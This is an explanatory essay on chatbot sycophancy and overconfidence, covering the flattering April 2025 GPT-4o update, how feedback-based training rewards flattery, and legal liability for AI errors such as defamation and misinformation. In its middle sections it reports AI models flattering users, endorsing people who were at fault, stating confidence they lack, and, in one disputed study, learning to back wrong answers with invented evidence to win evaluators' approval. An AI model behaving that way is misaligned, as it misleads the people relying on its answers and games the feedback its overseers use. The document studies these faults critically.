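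During training, OpenAI scores its chatbots' answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

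A simplified model shows how this could happen even if the main signal stayed the same. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 points lower than a candid one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 points higher. The developer combines the two by weight, which gives the flattering answer a net advantage, g. Training then multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e^(10g), where 10 stands for how hard the training pushes. If 30% of answers flattered the user beforehand, the results are:

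| Weight on main signal | Weight on thumbs signal | Net advantage of flattery (g) | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | −0.22 | 5% |
| 60% | 40% | +0.02 | 34% |
| 40% | 60% | +0.18 | 72% |

The numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows published work. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the effect from biased comparisons to the reward that a developer's scoring model learns from them, and then to the chatbot's behaviour. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises it, the effect depends on whether answers that endorse the user's view earn more reward on average than answers that don't. Raters can therefore prefer candour much of the time and still push the model towards flattery. The same paper cites an analysis of real preference data in which answers that matched a user's views were more likely to be preferred.

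OpenAI had three chances to catch the problem before release. Its offline tests, which put fixed sets of prompts to the model, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

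OpenAI had finished releasing the update by Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions in ChatGPT. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. By then the flattery was "a big story", the programmer and blogger Willison wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and several journalists had contacted him about it. OpenAI says it was watching usage and internal signals as well as user feedback that weekend, so the public mockery may not have been decisive. But the company's own measurements had favoured the update a few days earlier.

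### If the flattery had been milder

In the second row of the table, flattery rises from 30% of answers to 34%. Would OpenAI have noticed a change of that size?

The A/B test would probably not have stopped the update. Suppose users approved of 80% of the old version's answers and 81% of the new version's. With 5,000 answers from each version, that one-point gap could easily be chance. With 100,000 from each, the gap would be clear and would be a reason to release the update. A larger test reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't fix a measure that rewards the wrong answer.

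The expert testers would also have had less evidence. They thought the version that the public soon ridiculed was only "slightly" off, so a much milder one might have seemed normal. Users share absurd answers with each other, but a reply that is a little too kind looks like good manners, and each user sees only their own replies. OpenAI had not announced the April update, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

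A milder update would therefore probably have stayed in place, at least until OpenAI began testing for sycophancy. Some flattery does seem to have survived the rollback. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a test that rated each instance of sycophancy in long conversations from 1 to 3 for intensity. GPT-4o averaged 1.66 in ChatGPT, while its successor, GPT-5, averaged 0.78. If the testers used the restored version of GPT-4o, which seems likely, that version scored about twice as high as GPT-5 without drawing the public ridicule that the withdrawn update did.

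### What flattering advice does to a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots side with their users and how this affects people. They released a first version in October 2025 and published the final one in *Science* in March 2026.

They began by testing 11 models, including GPT-4o, on questions about personal conduct. Their main finding was that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was "48% higher". The paper labels this figure as a difference from the human rate, so it probably means 48 percentage points, which would put the models at 87%. If it means 48% more than 39%, the models were at about 58%.

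The clearest comparison uses 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the poster was 0% by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. A model that agreed with the forum's verdicts would have scored close to zero.

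The rates for general advice count only replies that clearly affirmed or clearly did not affirm what the user had done. For a typical model, that was 885 of the 3,027 replies, and most replies took no explicit side. A user is therefore less likely to receive explicit approval than the percentages suggest, although Cheng and colleagues found that people often read a neutral reply as approval.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the person at fault in one of four disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict with either an agreeable or a critical chatbot for eight turns. Those who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to the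 critical one. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 43% to 62% for feeling in the right and 21% to 28% for willingness to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, about 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

Participants preferred the replies that had this effect. They rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". Telling participants that an AI had written the reply lowered their trust in it but did not weaken its influence on them.

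As with the wrong answers on Stack Overflow, much of the loss falls on someone other than the user, here the sister who never gets an apology. She has not seen the conversation and has no account with the developer, and the user himself is satisfied.

The third experiment is the most realistic, but nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and the agreeable chatbot would have given them better advice. The experiments also recorded what people intended to do, not whether they later reconciled. Everyone received either endorsement or criticism, so the results don't show whether an agreeable chatbot leaves people worse off than no chatbot.

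### Advice compared with no advice

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include people who had no chatbot. Its 1,500 participants each completed ten of 30 tasks from economics and related fields, such as dividing an investment, forecasting a share price or deciding how much money to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, some discussed it with a version told to be more sycophantic, and some had no discussion.

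The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet among people who began with opposite leanings, those who used the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% expected the opposite. The chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Apparently it provided enough useful information to outweigh its flattery.

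The more sycophantic version did less to bring people closer to agreement, but even that version did not push them significantly further apart than having no chatbot. The results are reassuring about investments and forecasts but less informative about quarrels, where a user's self-image is at stake and the chatbot gets only one side of the story. On the tasks with no correct answer, closer agreement does not necessarily mean better decisions, because a chatbot that nudged everyone towards the same mistake would also bring them closer to agreement.

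Both studies' results fit a preference for moderate flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who compared some flattery with a lot of it, found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, while Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred flattery to criticism. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be near the level of flattery that people like best. If so, competition for users will discourage companies from releasing another model like the April 2025 GPT-4o, whose flattery became embarrassing, but not from releasing models that flatter more mildly.

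### Answers that sound surer than they should

A confident answer can please users in a similar way, because it seems to save them from having to check it. Suppose that checking an answer takes $2 worth of time and that acting on a wrong one costs $50. If an answer sounds 98% certain, a user expects to lose $1 by not checking, so it is sensible not to check. If such answers are actually right 82% of the time, the expected loss is $9. A hundred such users would save $200 worth of checking but lose $900 to wrong answers.

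Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how well people can judge an answer from its wording. When a model chooses an answer, it assigns a probability to each option. These probabilities help indicate which answers are likely to be wrong, but users don't normally see them. The researchers showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them how likely the answer was to be correct.

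They measured how well those estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the people, reading the models' ordinary explanations, scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The people also overestimated the accuracy of the answers to the multiple-choice questions.

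Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In a second set of experiments, the long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest replies had a median of nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People's AUC, a measure of how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance), was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest replies. A developer who rewarded the explanations users found most convincing would therefore tend to get longer ones.

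People's estimates improved on both measures when the researchers kept only the cases in which a model's wording matched its internal probability, expressing doubt about low-probability answers and certainty about high-probability ones. But people's own answers did not become more accurate. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, and participants chose the model's answer in 82% of the multiple-choice responses. A warning is more useful to someone who can look up the answer, which the participants couldn't do.

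The experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all several generations old. The researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. The gap may be larger or smaller for everyday questions put to a current chatbot.

### A disputed experiment on misleading answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training models for human approval makes their wrong answers more convincing. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs, then gave evaluators three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

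After the models were trained, evaluators accepted 6 to 14 percentage points more of their work, but the work was hardly more accurate. In one of the story experiments, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%. For programs, it rose by 18 points. Some models had learned to support wrong answers with invented evidence, or to write faulty programs that passed the simple checks people usually try.

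Later work has weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that the training setup cut off most of each story. In 86% to 88% of cases, the model being trained did not receive enough of the story to work out the answer. The model that scored its answers saw none of the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good, and the model being trained could not learn to be right. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

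When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so they have not shown that the original result was entirely an artefact. They accept that training for approval can reward misleading answers, but object that the experiment reveals little about training with paid raters who can see the relevant material. They also agree that training on ordinary users' reactions has already produced misleading behaviour in real products. The GPT-4o update is therefore better evidence than the experiment that feedback can reward a fault, though the fault was flattery, not a hidden factual error.

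### Flattery and confidence in 2026

Developers can reply that they no longer have to wait for complaints. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its approval process and promised to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. Anthropic also measures sycophancy. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports results from the company's own automated audit, which scores sycophancy from 1 (least) to 10 (most). Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 over about 4,000 test conversations and its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged 1.77, a difference far too small for users to have demanded it.

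Rates don't always fall, however. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models and found that average sycophancy scores rose modestly from 1.43 to 1.83, then fell back to 1.48. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend.

A low sycophancy score can also mean that the test is out of date. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), current models scored at or near zero on older tests, which check whether a model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. But a model that passes those tests can still tell a man that he was right to ignore his sister. On a newer benchmark of social sycophancy, one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, validated the user in 80% of replies to general questions, compared with 30% for people. That sample had only ten prompts, so the percentages are rough.

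Klem and Peters used the same benchmark on a much larger scale, collecting 57,000 responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through both the consumer apps and the APIs. The apps generally gave more sycophantic answers than the APIs. In the most extreme case, the odds of a sycophantic answer were 7.56 times as high in the app, which would raise a 20% rate to 65%. Of 113 earlier studies of sycophancy, 96% had tested models mainly through APIs, so they may have understated how often the public gets sycophantic answers.

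DeepSeek was an exception on one measure. Klem and Peters gave each model both sides of the same dispute in separate conversations and counted how often it told both people they were not at fault. DeepSeek did this in 82.3% of disputes through its API and 43% in its app. The researchers limited each answer to a one-line verdict without explanation, and most people don't ask for advice that way. Still, the two verdicts cannot both be right if either person was at fault, and neither user would see the verdict the other received.

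Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, varies just as much. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measures overconfidence as average stated confidence minus the share of correct answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol placed almost all its answers in the top confidence band. Its stated confidence in that band averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of those answers were correct, a gap of nearly 16 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same questions and mildly overconfident on a version that buried the relevant evidence.

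Another test, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The average gap was 27 points for Gemini 3 and 12 for Gemini 3.1, the latter about the same as for the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the other models were badly overconfident when they stated high confidence. The improvement between the Gemini versions again suggests that developers can reduce a fault that few users would recognise, whatever caused this change.

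Even an overconfident model may be able to tell which of its answers are more likely to be wrong. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a version of GPT-5.6 Sol choose unsolved mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and then attempt 87 of them. Its estimates had an AUC of 0.714, meaning they distinguished fairly well between the problems it went on to solve and the rest. A chatbot with this ability could express more doubt about its weaker answers.

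This could lower the developer's ratings. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people rated the agreeable chatbot above the critical one, and the agreeable one endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. In the imagined disputes, a warm tone did not make criticism noticeably more popular. But the critical chatbot disapproved of every user, while a well-calibrated adviser would criticise only those who deserved it. Neither the live-chat experiment nor Conlon and Schwardmann's measured how many users such an adviser would lose.

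## Which AI errors reach court, alone or combined

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger could buy a ticket first and apply for the discount within 90 days. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, then applied. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after the journey. It later offered a $200 coupon.

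Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides claims of up to C$5,000 online. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 for the extra fare, plus C$161.14 in interest and fees. It rejected Air Canada's arguments that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions and that the chatbot's reply linked to the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

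Few people who get a wrong answer could bring such a simple case. Moffatt had a screenshot of the reply and could calculate the loss as the difference between two fares. The same company gave the advice, sold the ticket and kept the money, so there was only one possible defendant. The tribunal charged C$125 and did not require a lawyer. Moffatt was also certain to notice the error, because Air Canada's refusal revealed it.

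If ChatGPT had given the same advice, the claim would have been much harder to win, because OpenAI would not have sold the ticket. Canadian and American courts are reluctant to compensate a purely financial loss caused by careless words unless the speaker took on some responsibility towards the listener. An airline does that when it answers its customers' questions about its fares, but it is less clear that the company behind a general chatbot does. The case is also weak evidence of how courts will treat language models, because the airline's chatbot in 2022 probably wasn't one.

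### False accusations against named people

Most known lawsuits over what chatbots and AI search tools say about people are for defamation, meaning a false statement that damages someone's reputation. The person suing is usually the subject of the answer, not the person who asked the question.

The developer won the first American case to reach a decision. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit over gun rights, and the answer included a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* reports that a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three grounds, each sufficient on its own. One was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the answer as fact. According to Bensinger's *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?*, the journalist had distrusted the answer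 and quickly established that it was false. The judge also found that OpenAI had not been at fault and that Walters had no damages to recover. The law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026) describes these grounds as narrow and notes that harder cases are pending.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has better evidence of a loss. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that the company's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but no such lawsuit existed. Bensinger writes that managers tried Google's correction tools without success before the company sued in March 2025. The case still appears to be undecided.

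Wolf River learned about the error only because customers explained why they were leaving. If they had just stopped calling, the company would have seen a drop in sales with many possible causes. The customers may also have lost out if they hired a more expensive or less competent installer. But none of them seems likely to sue Google over that, and they would struggle to show what a contract they never completed would have been worth.

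Several courts ruled on Google's AI tools in 2026. On 28 May, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop publishing most of the disputed claims about two related publishing companies (LG München I, 2026). AI Overviews had associated the companies with subscription traps and other scams, apparently by confusing them with other firms. None of the pages it linked to made that connection. The court therefore treated the summary as Google's own statement, so Google could not rely on the legal protection for companies that only host or link to other people's content.

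Google argued that users could check the links and knew that they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court replied that a summary is complete in itself, so readers usually have no reason to check it. It compared this to a newspaper's liability for a false headline even if the article corrects it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. It also saw a gap in the law if Google were responsible only for obvious errors, because the publishers could not sue the websites, which had never made the claims.

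The Munich order was a preliminary injunction. It awarded no damages, but Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that Google planned to appeal.

In July an American judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to continue suing Google over 22 statements by its AI tools, including false accusations of sexual assault. The ruling, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), did not decide whether Google was liable. Under Delaware's rules, a claim survives at this stage if success is reasonably conceivable. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI produced a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that this statement was unreliable, since Starbuck's complaint is that its AI produces false statements.

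A federal judge in Illinois also let part of a case proceed in September. James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, says Google's AI Overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence (Bot Mutiny, *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google*, 2026). Google had also argued in this case that its disclaimers meant ordinary users would not take the summaries as fact (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). In his amended complaint, Keene says the false statements continued long after he reported them.

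In the United States, a public figure suing for defamation has to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A developer rarely knows about one wrong answer among billions, but it's harder to claim ignorance after several warnings. The Munich court also found that even if Google had to check a summary only after someone reported it, the publishers had done so. A complaint can therefore create evidence for a lawsuit, which helps people falsely accused of crimes by an AI, but not an air passenger who never realises that an answer was wrong.

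### Why court cases are an unusual sample

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted the eighth and ninth AI defamation suits in American courts in June 2026. By the earlier estimates, Google alone may show tens of billions of wrong summaries a year. Even if the count missed most of the lawsuits, almost none of these errors would have reached court.

The AI errors that reach court are unlike the rest. In each of the following cases, one person or family says it suffered a large loss, and had a strong reason to find out who was responsible. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* (2026), a Utah man says he lost clients and came close to bankruptcy because of false accusations of sex crimes. In Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac says he lost a concert after the organisers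 read a false statement that he was a convicted sex offender. He wants at least $1.5 million. Families have also sued chatbot companies over the deaths of relatives.

In defamation cases, many courts also presume that some accusations, including those of serious crimes, have harmed the victim's reputation, so the victim does not have to prove an exact financial loss. A voter who missed a deadline or a traveller who bought unnecessary insurance gets no such presumption.

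The two lawsuits from June 2026 accuse AI tools of overstating what published documents alleged, rather than inventing accusations, so they come closer to the mild errors in the earlier cases. But an overstatement about a person can be defamatory, while one about a diabetes drug usually isn't, even if far more people rely on it. We therefore can't judge from the court record which AI errors are common or which do the most damage in total.

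### When many users can sue together

A class action makes small claims affordable and can include people who never noticed their loss. An American court will usually allow one for damages only if the important questions have the same answer for every member and outweigh the individual questions.

AI can make it easier to combine claims by replacing many decision-makers with one system. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class action for about 1.5 million women who said the retailer had discriminated against them in pay and promotion. Thousands of managers had made the decisions, and the women could not show that a common policy explained them. If one program had made every decision, their lawyers could have tested it for discrimination.

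Derek Mobley is bringing a similar case against Workday, whose software helps employers screen job applicants. He says the software rejected him because of his age, race and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join his age claim, even though they had applied to many different employers. Workday denies discriminating, and the judge could still separate the claims.

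Personalised answers have the opposite effect. Suppose a bank replaces a web page about savings accounts with a chatbot. If the page contained a false statement, every reader saw the same one. The chatbot's answer may depend on how each customer words the question and what they said earlier, and even two people who ask the same question can get different answers. A court may then have to read thousands of conversations to decide who was misled.

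The false answer about travel insurance would be a mixed case. Everyone told that the Schengen states required it could use the same proof that this was wrong. But OpenAI could ask whether each person believed the answer and bought a policy because of it, or would have bought one anyway.

Software can also help answer some of the individual questions. If a hospital used a badly designed program to look for cancer in scans, an expert could run the stored scans through a better program and list the patients whose results changed. The parties would not have to pay a specialist to examine every patient's case from the beginning. But two equally accurate programs can disagree about the same scan, so a patient's result might change because of which replacement the expert chose, not because of the original fault.

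### A chatbot that recommends the firm's own products

Suppose a brokerage firm's chatbot recommends investments, and the law requires it to act in customers' interests. An honest chatbot would have recommended the firm's more profitable products to 4,000 customers, for whom they were suitable, but this one recommends them to 5,000. Statistics can show that it steered about 1,000 people wrongly, but not which ones. Its answers vary so much that the same customer might get different advice by asking again.

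This is a probabilistic wrong, like the slanted care assessments in the earlier example. Each of the 5,000 customers has a 20% chance of being a victim. In an ordinary civil case, a customer must show that the firm more likely than not caused the loss, so all 5,000 claims would fail.

If the chatbot steered 1,000 customers wrongly and each lost $500, the total harm is $500,000. The table compares what the firm would pay under three rules. Its second row assumes that the chatbot steered 5,000 customers wrongly instead of 1,000, and that the court accepts the statistics as proof.

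| Wrongly steered | Received the recommendation | Chance that each is a victim | Actual harm | Firm pays if each must prove "more likely than not" | Firm pays if everyone recovers in full | Firm pays in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 20% | $0.5 million | $0 | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 5,000 | 9,000 | 56% | $2.5 million | $4.5 million | $4.5 million | $2.5 million |

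Under the usual rule, the firm pays nothing for a moderate slant and too much for a severe one. A proportionate rule would instead make it pay for the harm it did. In the first row, the court would divide $500,000 among 5,000 customers, or $100 each.

The legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed this approach for people exposed to toxic chemicals. Researchers may know that a product caused a fifth of the cancers in a town without knowing which ones. Judges have mostly been reluctant to adopt the approach. Under it, the 1,000 victims recover only a fifth of their losses, and the other 4,000 customers get money for a loss they never had. It makes more sense for deterring firms than for compensating customers, though the customers would otherwise get nothing.

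### Wrongs that exist only in the total

An aggregate wrong differs from the brokerage example, where some customers had a valid claim but nobody could tell which ones. In an aggregate wrong, no single person would have a valid claim even if all the facts were known.

Copyright gives the clearest example. Suppose a company unlawfully trains a language model on 100,000 little-known books, and the writers ask for the profit it made from their work. Leaving out any one book would not have changed the model's quality or the profit, so each book's contribution, measured this way, is zero. But leaving out all 100,000 might have made the model too poor to sell, so the books' contribution as a group could be the whole profit, even though their individual contributions add up to zero.

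Something similar could happen with slanted answers. If a chatbot gives a slightly one-sided account of a tax proposal, an individual reader probably hasn't suffered a loss that a court would recognise. But if enough readers change their minds, the proposal might fail because of the slant. A class action would not automatically help, because a class normally combines claims that its members already have. Judges have some freedom in deciding how much of an unlawful profit a company must give up, so they might be able to help the authors, but the readers would probably need a new law.

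### Two ways to make group claims easier

Lawmakers could make the developer liable instead of the businesses that use its model. The developer's decisions about training and testing are the same for everyone, while each business may adapt the model and each user may ask something different. In current copyright lawsuits, for example, a class of authors can often establish from the company's records whether it trained a model on their books. They have a much harder time showing, book by book, that the model later produced an unlawful copy, which may depend on how a user worded the request.

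Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, required developers of certain systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. But only the state attorney general could enforce it, so it did not allow class actions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, Goldberg and Hansen object that developers can't foresee or control everything that others do with their models. This objection is strongest for models that anyone can download and change, and weaker for faults in the developer's own chatbot.

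The other option is to make a company liable for using a forbidden system, regardless of how it affected each person. Massachusetts bars employers from making job applicants take a lie detector test. An applicant there sued the pharmacy chain CVS over video interviews scored by software, allegedly for honesty among other things. If the software counted as a lie detector, every applicant who took the interview had the same claim, including those who got the job, and none would need to prove what would have happened with a different system.

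A similar law could award a fixed sum to each customer whose adviser used a chatbot that had failed a required accuracy test. The sum would be hard to choose. In the earlier example of an error that cost 50 million users $2 each, paying each user $100 would total $5 billion, fifty times the harm. A firm facing that risk might stop offering useful advice as well as bad advice. A payment of $2 would match the harm, but lawmakers would then have to set a low sum for every mild error and know the average loss in advance.

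### Arbitration clauses

Many American consumers give up the right to join a class action when they accept a company's terms of service. The terms send disputes to private arbitration and require each customer to bring their claim alone.

In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple charged $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free tried to sue on behalf of themselves and other customers. California's courts often refused to enforce bans on class actions in small consumer cases, but the Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode California's rule. AT&T's arbitration terms were fairly generous. The company promised at least $7,500 to a customer who won more in arbitration than its last offer. But a customer who hasn't noticed a $30 loss won't start arbitration.

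The main AI companies differ on whether users must arbitrate disputes. In 2025, OpenAI's and Microsoft's consumer terms required most American users to arbitrate individually, though OpenAI let new users opt out within 30 days. Google's general terms and Anthropic's consumer terms sent disputes to courts in California. Companies can change these terms, and few users read them. Wolf River and other defamation plaintiffs can usually avoid arbitration clauses because they are suing over what the AI told somebody else, which is another reason their cases are easier to find in court records.

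Lawyers sometimes respond by filing thousands of arbitration claims at once. The company usually has to pay a fee for each, which can make its arbitration clause expensive. In 2020 the delivery company DoorDash tried to avoid paying about $9.5 million in fees for more than 5,000 couriers' claims. Judge Alsup, who had decided the Inc21 case, ordered the company to arbitrate. Mass filing works only if lawyers can find thousands of people who know they have a claim and are willing to sign up. OpenAI's terms also included rules for handling similar claims in batches.

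### Errors without a provable loss

Federal courts in the United States also require each person who recovers damages to have suffered a concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the credit agency TransUnion had compared customers' names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. It checked only first and last names, so it flagged many innocent people. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of the 8,185 class members to other businesses, and the Supreme Court allowed those people to sue for damages over the reports. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files but could not recover damages for it, because nobody had shown that it reached a business during the period covered by the case.

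A wrong chatbot answer that nobody acts on may be like an alert that stays in a file. The traveller who bought insurance because of ChatGPT's answer spent money and could probably show a concrete harm, but someone who read the same answer and stayed at home could not. A class of everyone who received the answer would therefore include many people with no claim for damages, and separating them would raise the individual questions that a class action is meant to avoid. Goldberg and Hansen point out that state courts are not bound by the federal rule, so some of these cases could continue there.

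The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Lloyd v Google* (2021). Richard Lloyd, a former head of the consumer group Which?, sued on behalf of more than four million iPhone users whose browsing Google had allegedly tracked without permission in 2011 and 2012. He asked for the same sum for each user, to avoid having to prove what had happened to each one, and suggested £750, or about £3 billion in total. The court refused because, under the data protection law then in force, each person had to show financial loss or distress, and the amount depended on what Google had done with that person's data.

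The court left open a two-stage process, in which a representative first establishes that the company broke the law and individuals then claim their own damages. But the first stage brings in no money, so few investors would pay for it. Britain has a more generous system for competition claims, which lets a representative act for everyone who does not opt out. That system would help with a wrong AI answer only if lawyers could connect the error to an abuse of market power or another breach of competition law.

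### What European law will cover

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the person has shown that it is likely.

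These rules would make lawsuits over AI much easier, but only for certain losses. The directive covers:

- Death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- Damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- Destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work

The directive does not cover discrimination, lost votes or purely financial losses such as an unnecessary insurance premium, an unclaimed flight refund or a poor investment. It has dropped the €500 threshold for property damage, so a small loss can now qualify if it is of a kind the directive covers. Most of the errors in the earlier cases fall outside the directive because of the kind of loss they cause, not the amount.

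Even a physical injury might not qualify if it came from bad advice. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive likewise says in its introductory text that information is not a product. Judges will have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous answer is a defect in the software or just bad information. The argument for a defect is stronger than it was for the newspaper, because the software is made to answer questions.

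A separate directive, in force since 2023, lets approved organisations such as consumer associations bring representative actions. They can ask a court to stop a company from breaking certain EU consumer laws or to make it compensate consumers. To stop a practice, they don't have to prove that anyone lost money or that the company was careless. An association that found a misleading answer by testing a chatbot could therefore act before any user complained, but it would have to show that the answer broke one of the laws the directive lists.

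Compensation is harder to obtain. Each member state decides whether consumers must join an action or are included unless they opt out, but consumers who live in another country always have to join. People who don't know about their loss are unlikely to join. The losing side also normally pays the winner's legal costs, which discourages weak claims but can also deter a small association from bringing a strong one.

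### The case against easier class actions

Making group lawsuits easier would also encourage some bad ones. Goldberg and Hansen argue that lawyers who profit from enforcing a rule will look for minor, technical violations, whether or not anyone was harmed. Goldberg works at a firm that defends companies against such lawsuits, but the paper's main example is a real problem. An American law on unwanted calls and texts allows damages of up to $1,500 for each one, with no limit on the total. One jury's verdict led to $925 million in damages against ViSalus, a marketing company. An appeals court upheld the company's liability but ordered a review of whether the amount was constitutional.

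A large class can pressure a company to settle even when the claim is weak. Suppose lawyers demand $1 billion over a chatbot's errors, and the developer thinks it has a 95% chance of winning. Its expected loss is still $50 million, and a trial would cost another $10 million, so it would save money by settling for $30 million. That calculation is the same whether or not the errors did any damage. If they did $1 billion of damage, the settlement covers only 3% of it. If the $1 billion is instead the total of fixed payments to people who lost nothing, the developer pays $30 million only because it was sued.

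Goldberg and Hansen would leave penalties to public officials, who can give a company a chance to correct an honest mistake. Injured people could still sue under existing consumer and discrimination laws, but the right to sue individually is of little use to someone who has lost $2.

Class members often get little from a settlement either. In 2019 the FTC studied consumer class actions in which people had to file a claim to be paid. The median share who filed was 9%, and the average, weighted by the number of people notified, was 4%. In the $2 error example, 4% of the 50 million users would be two million people. If the developer pays each of them $2 and pays the lawyers $10 million, its bill is $14 million for $100 million of harm. The fix that would have spared half the users costs $10 million but would have cut the bill by only about $7 million, so the developer would still not make it.

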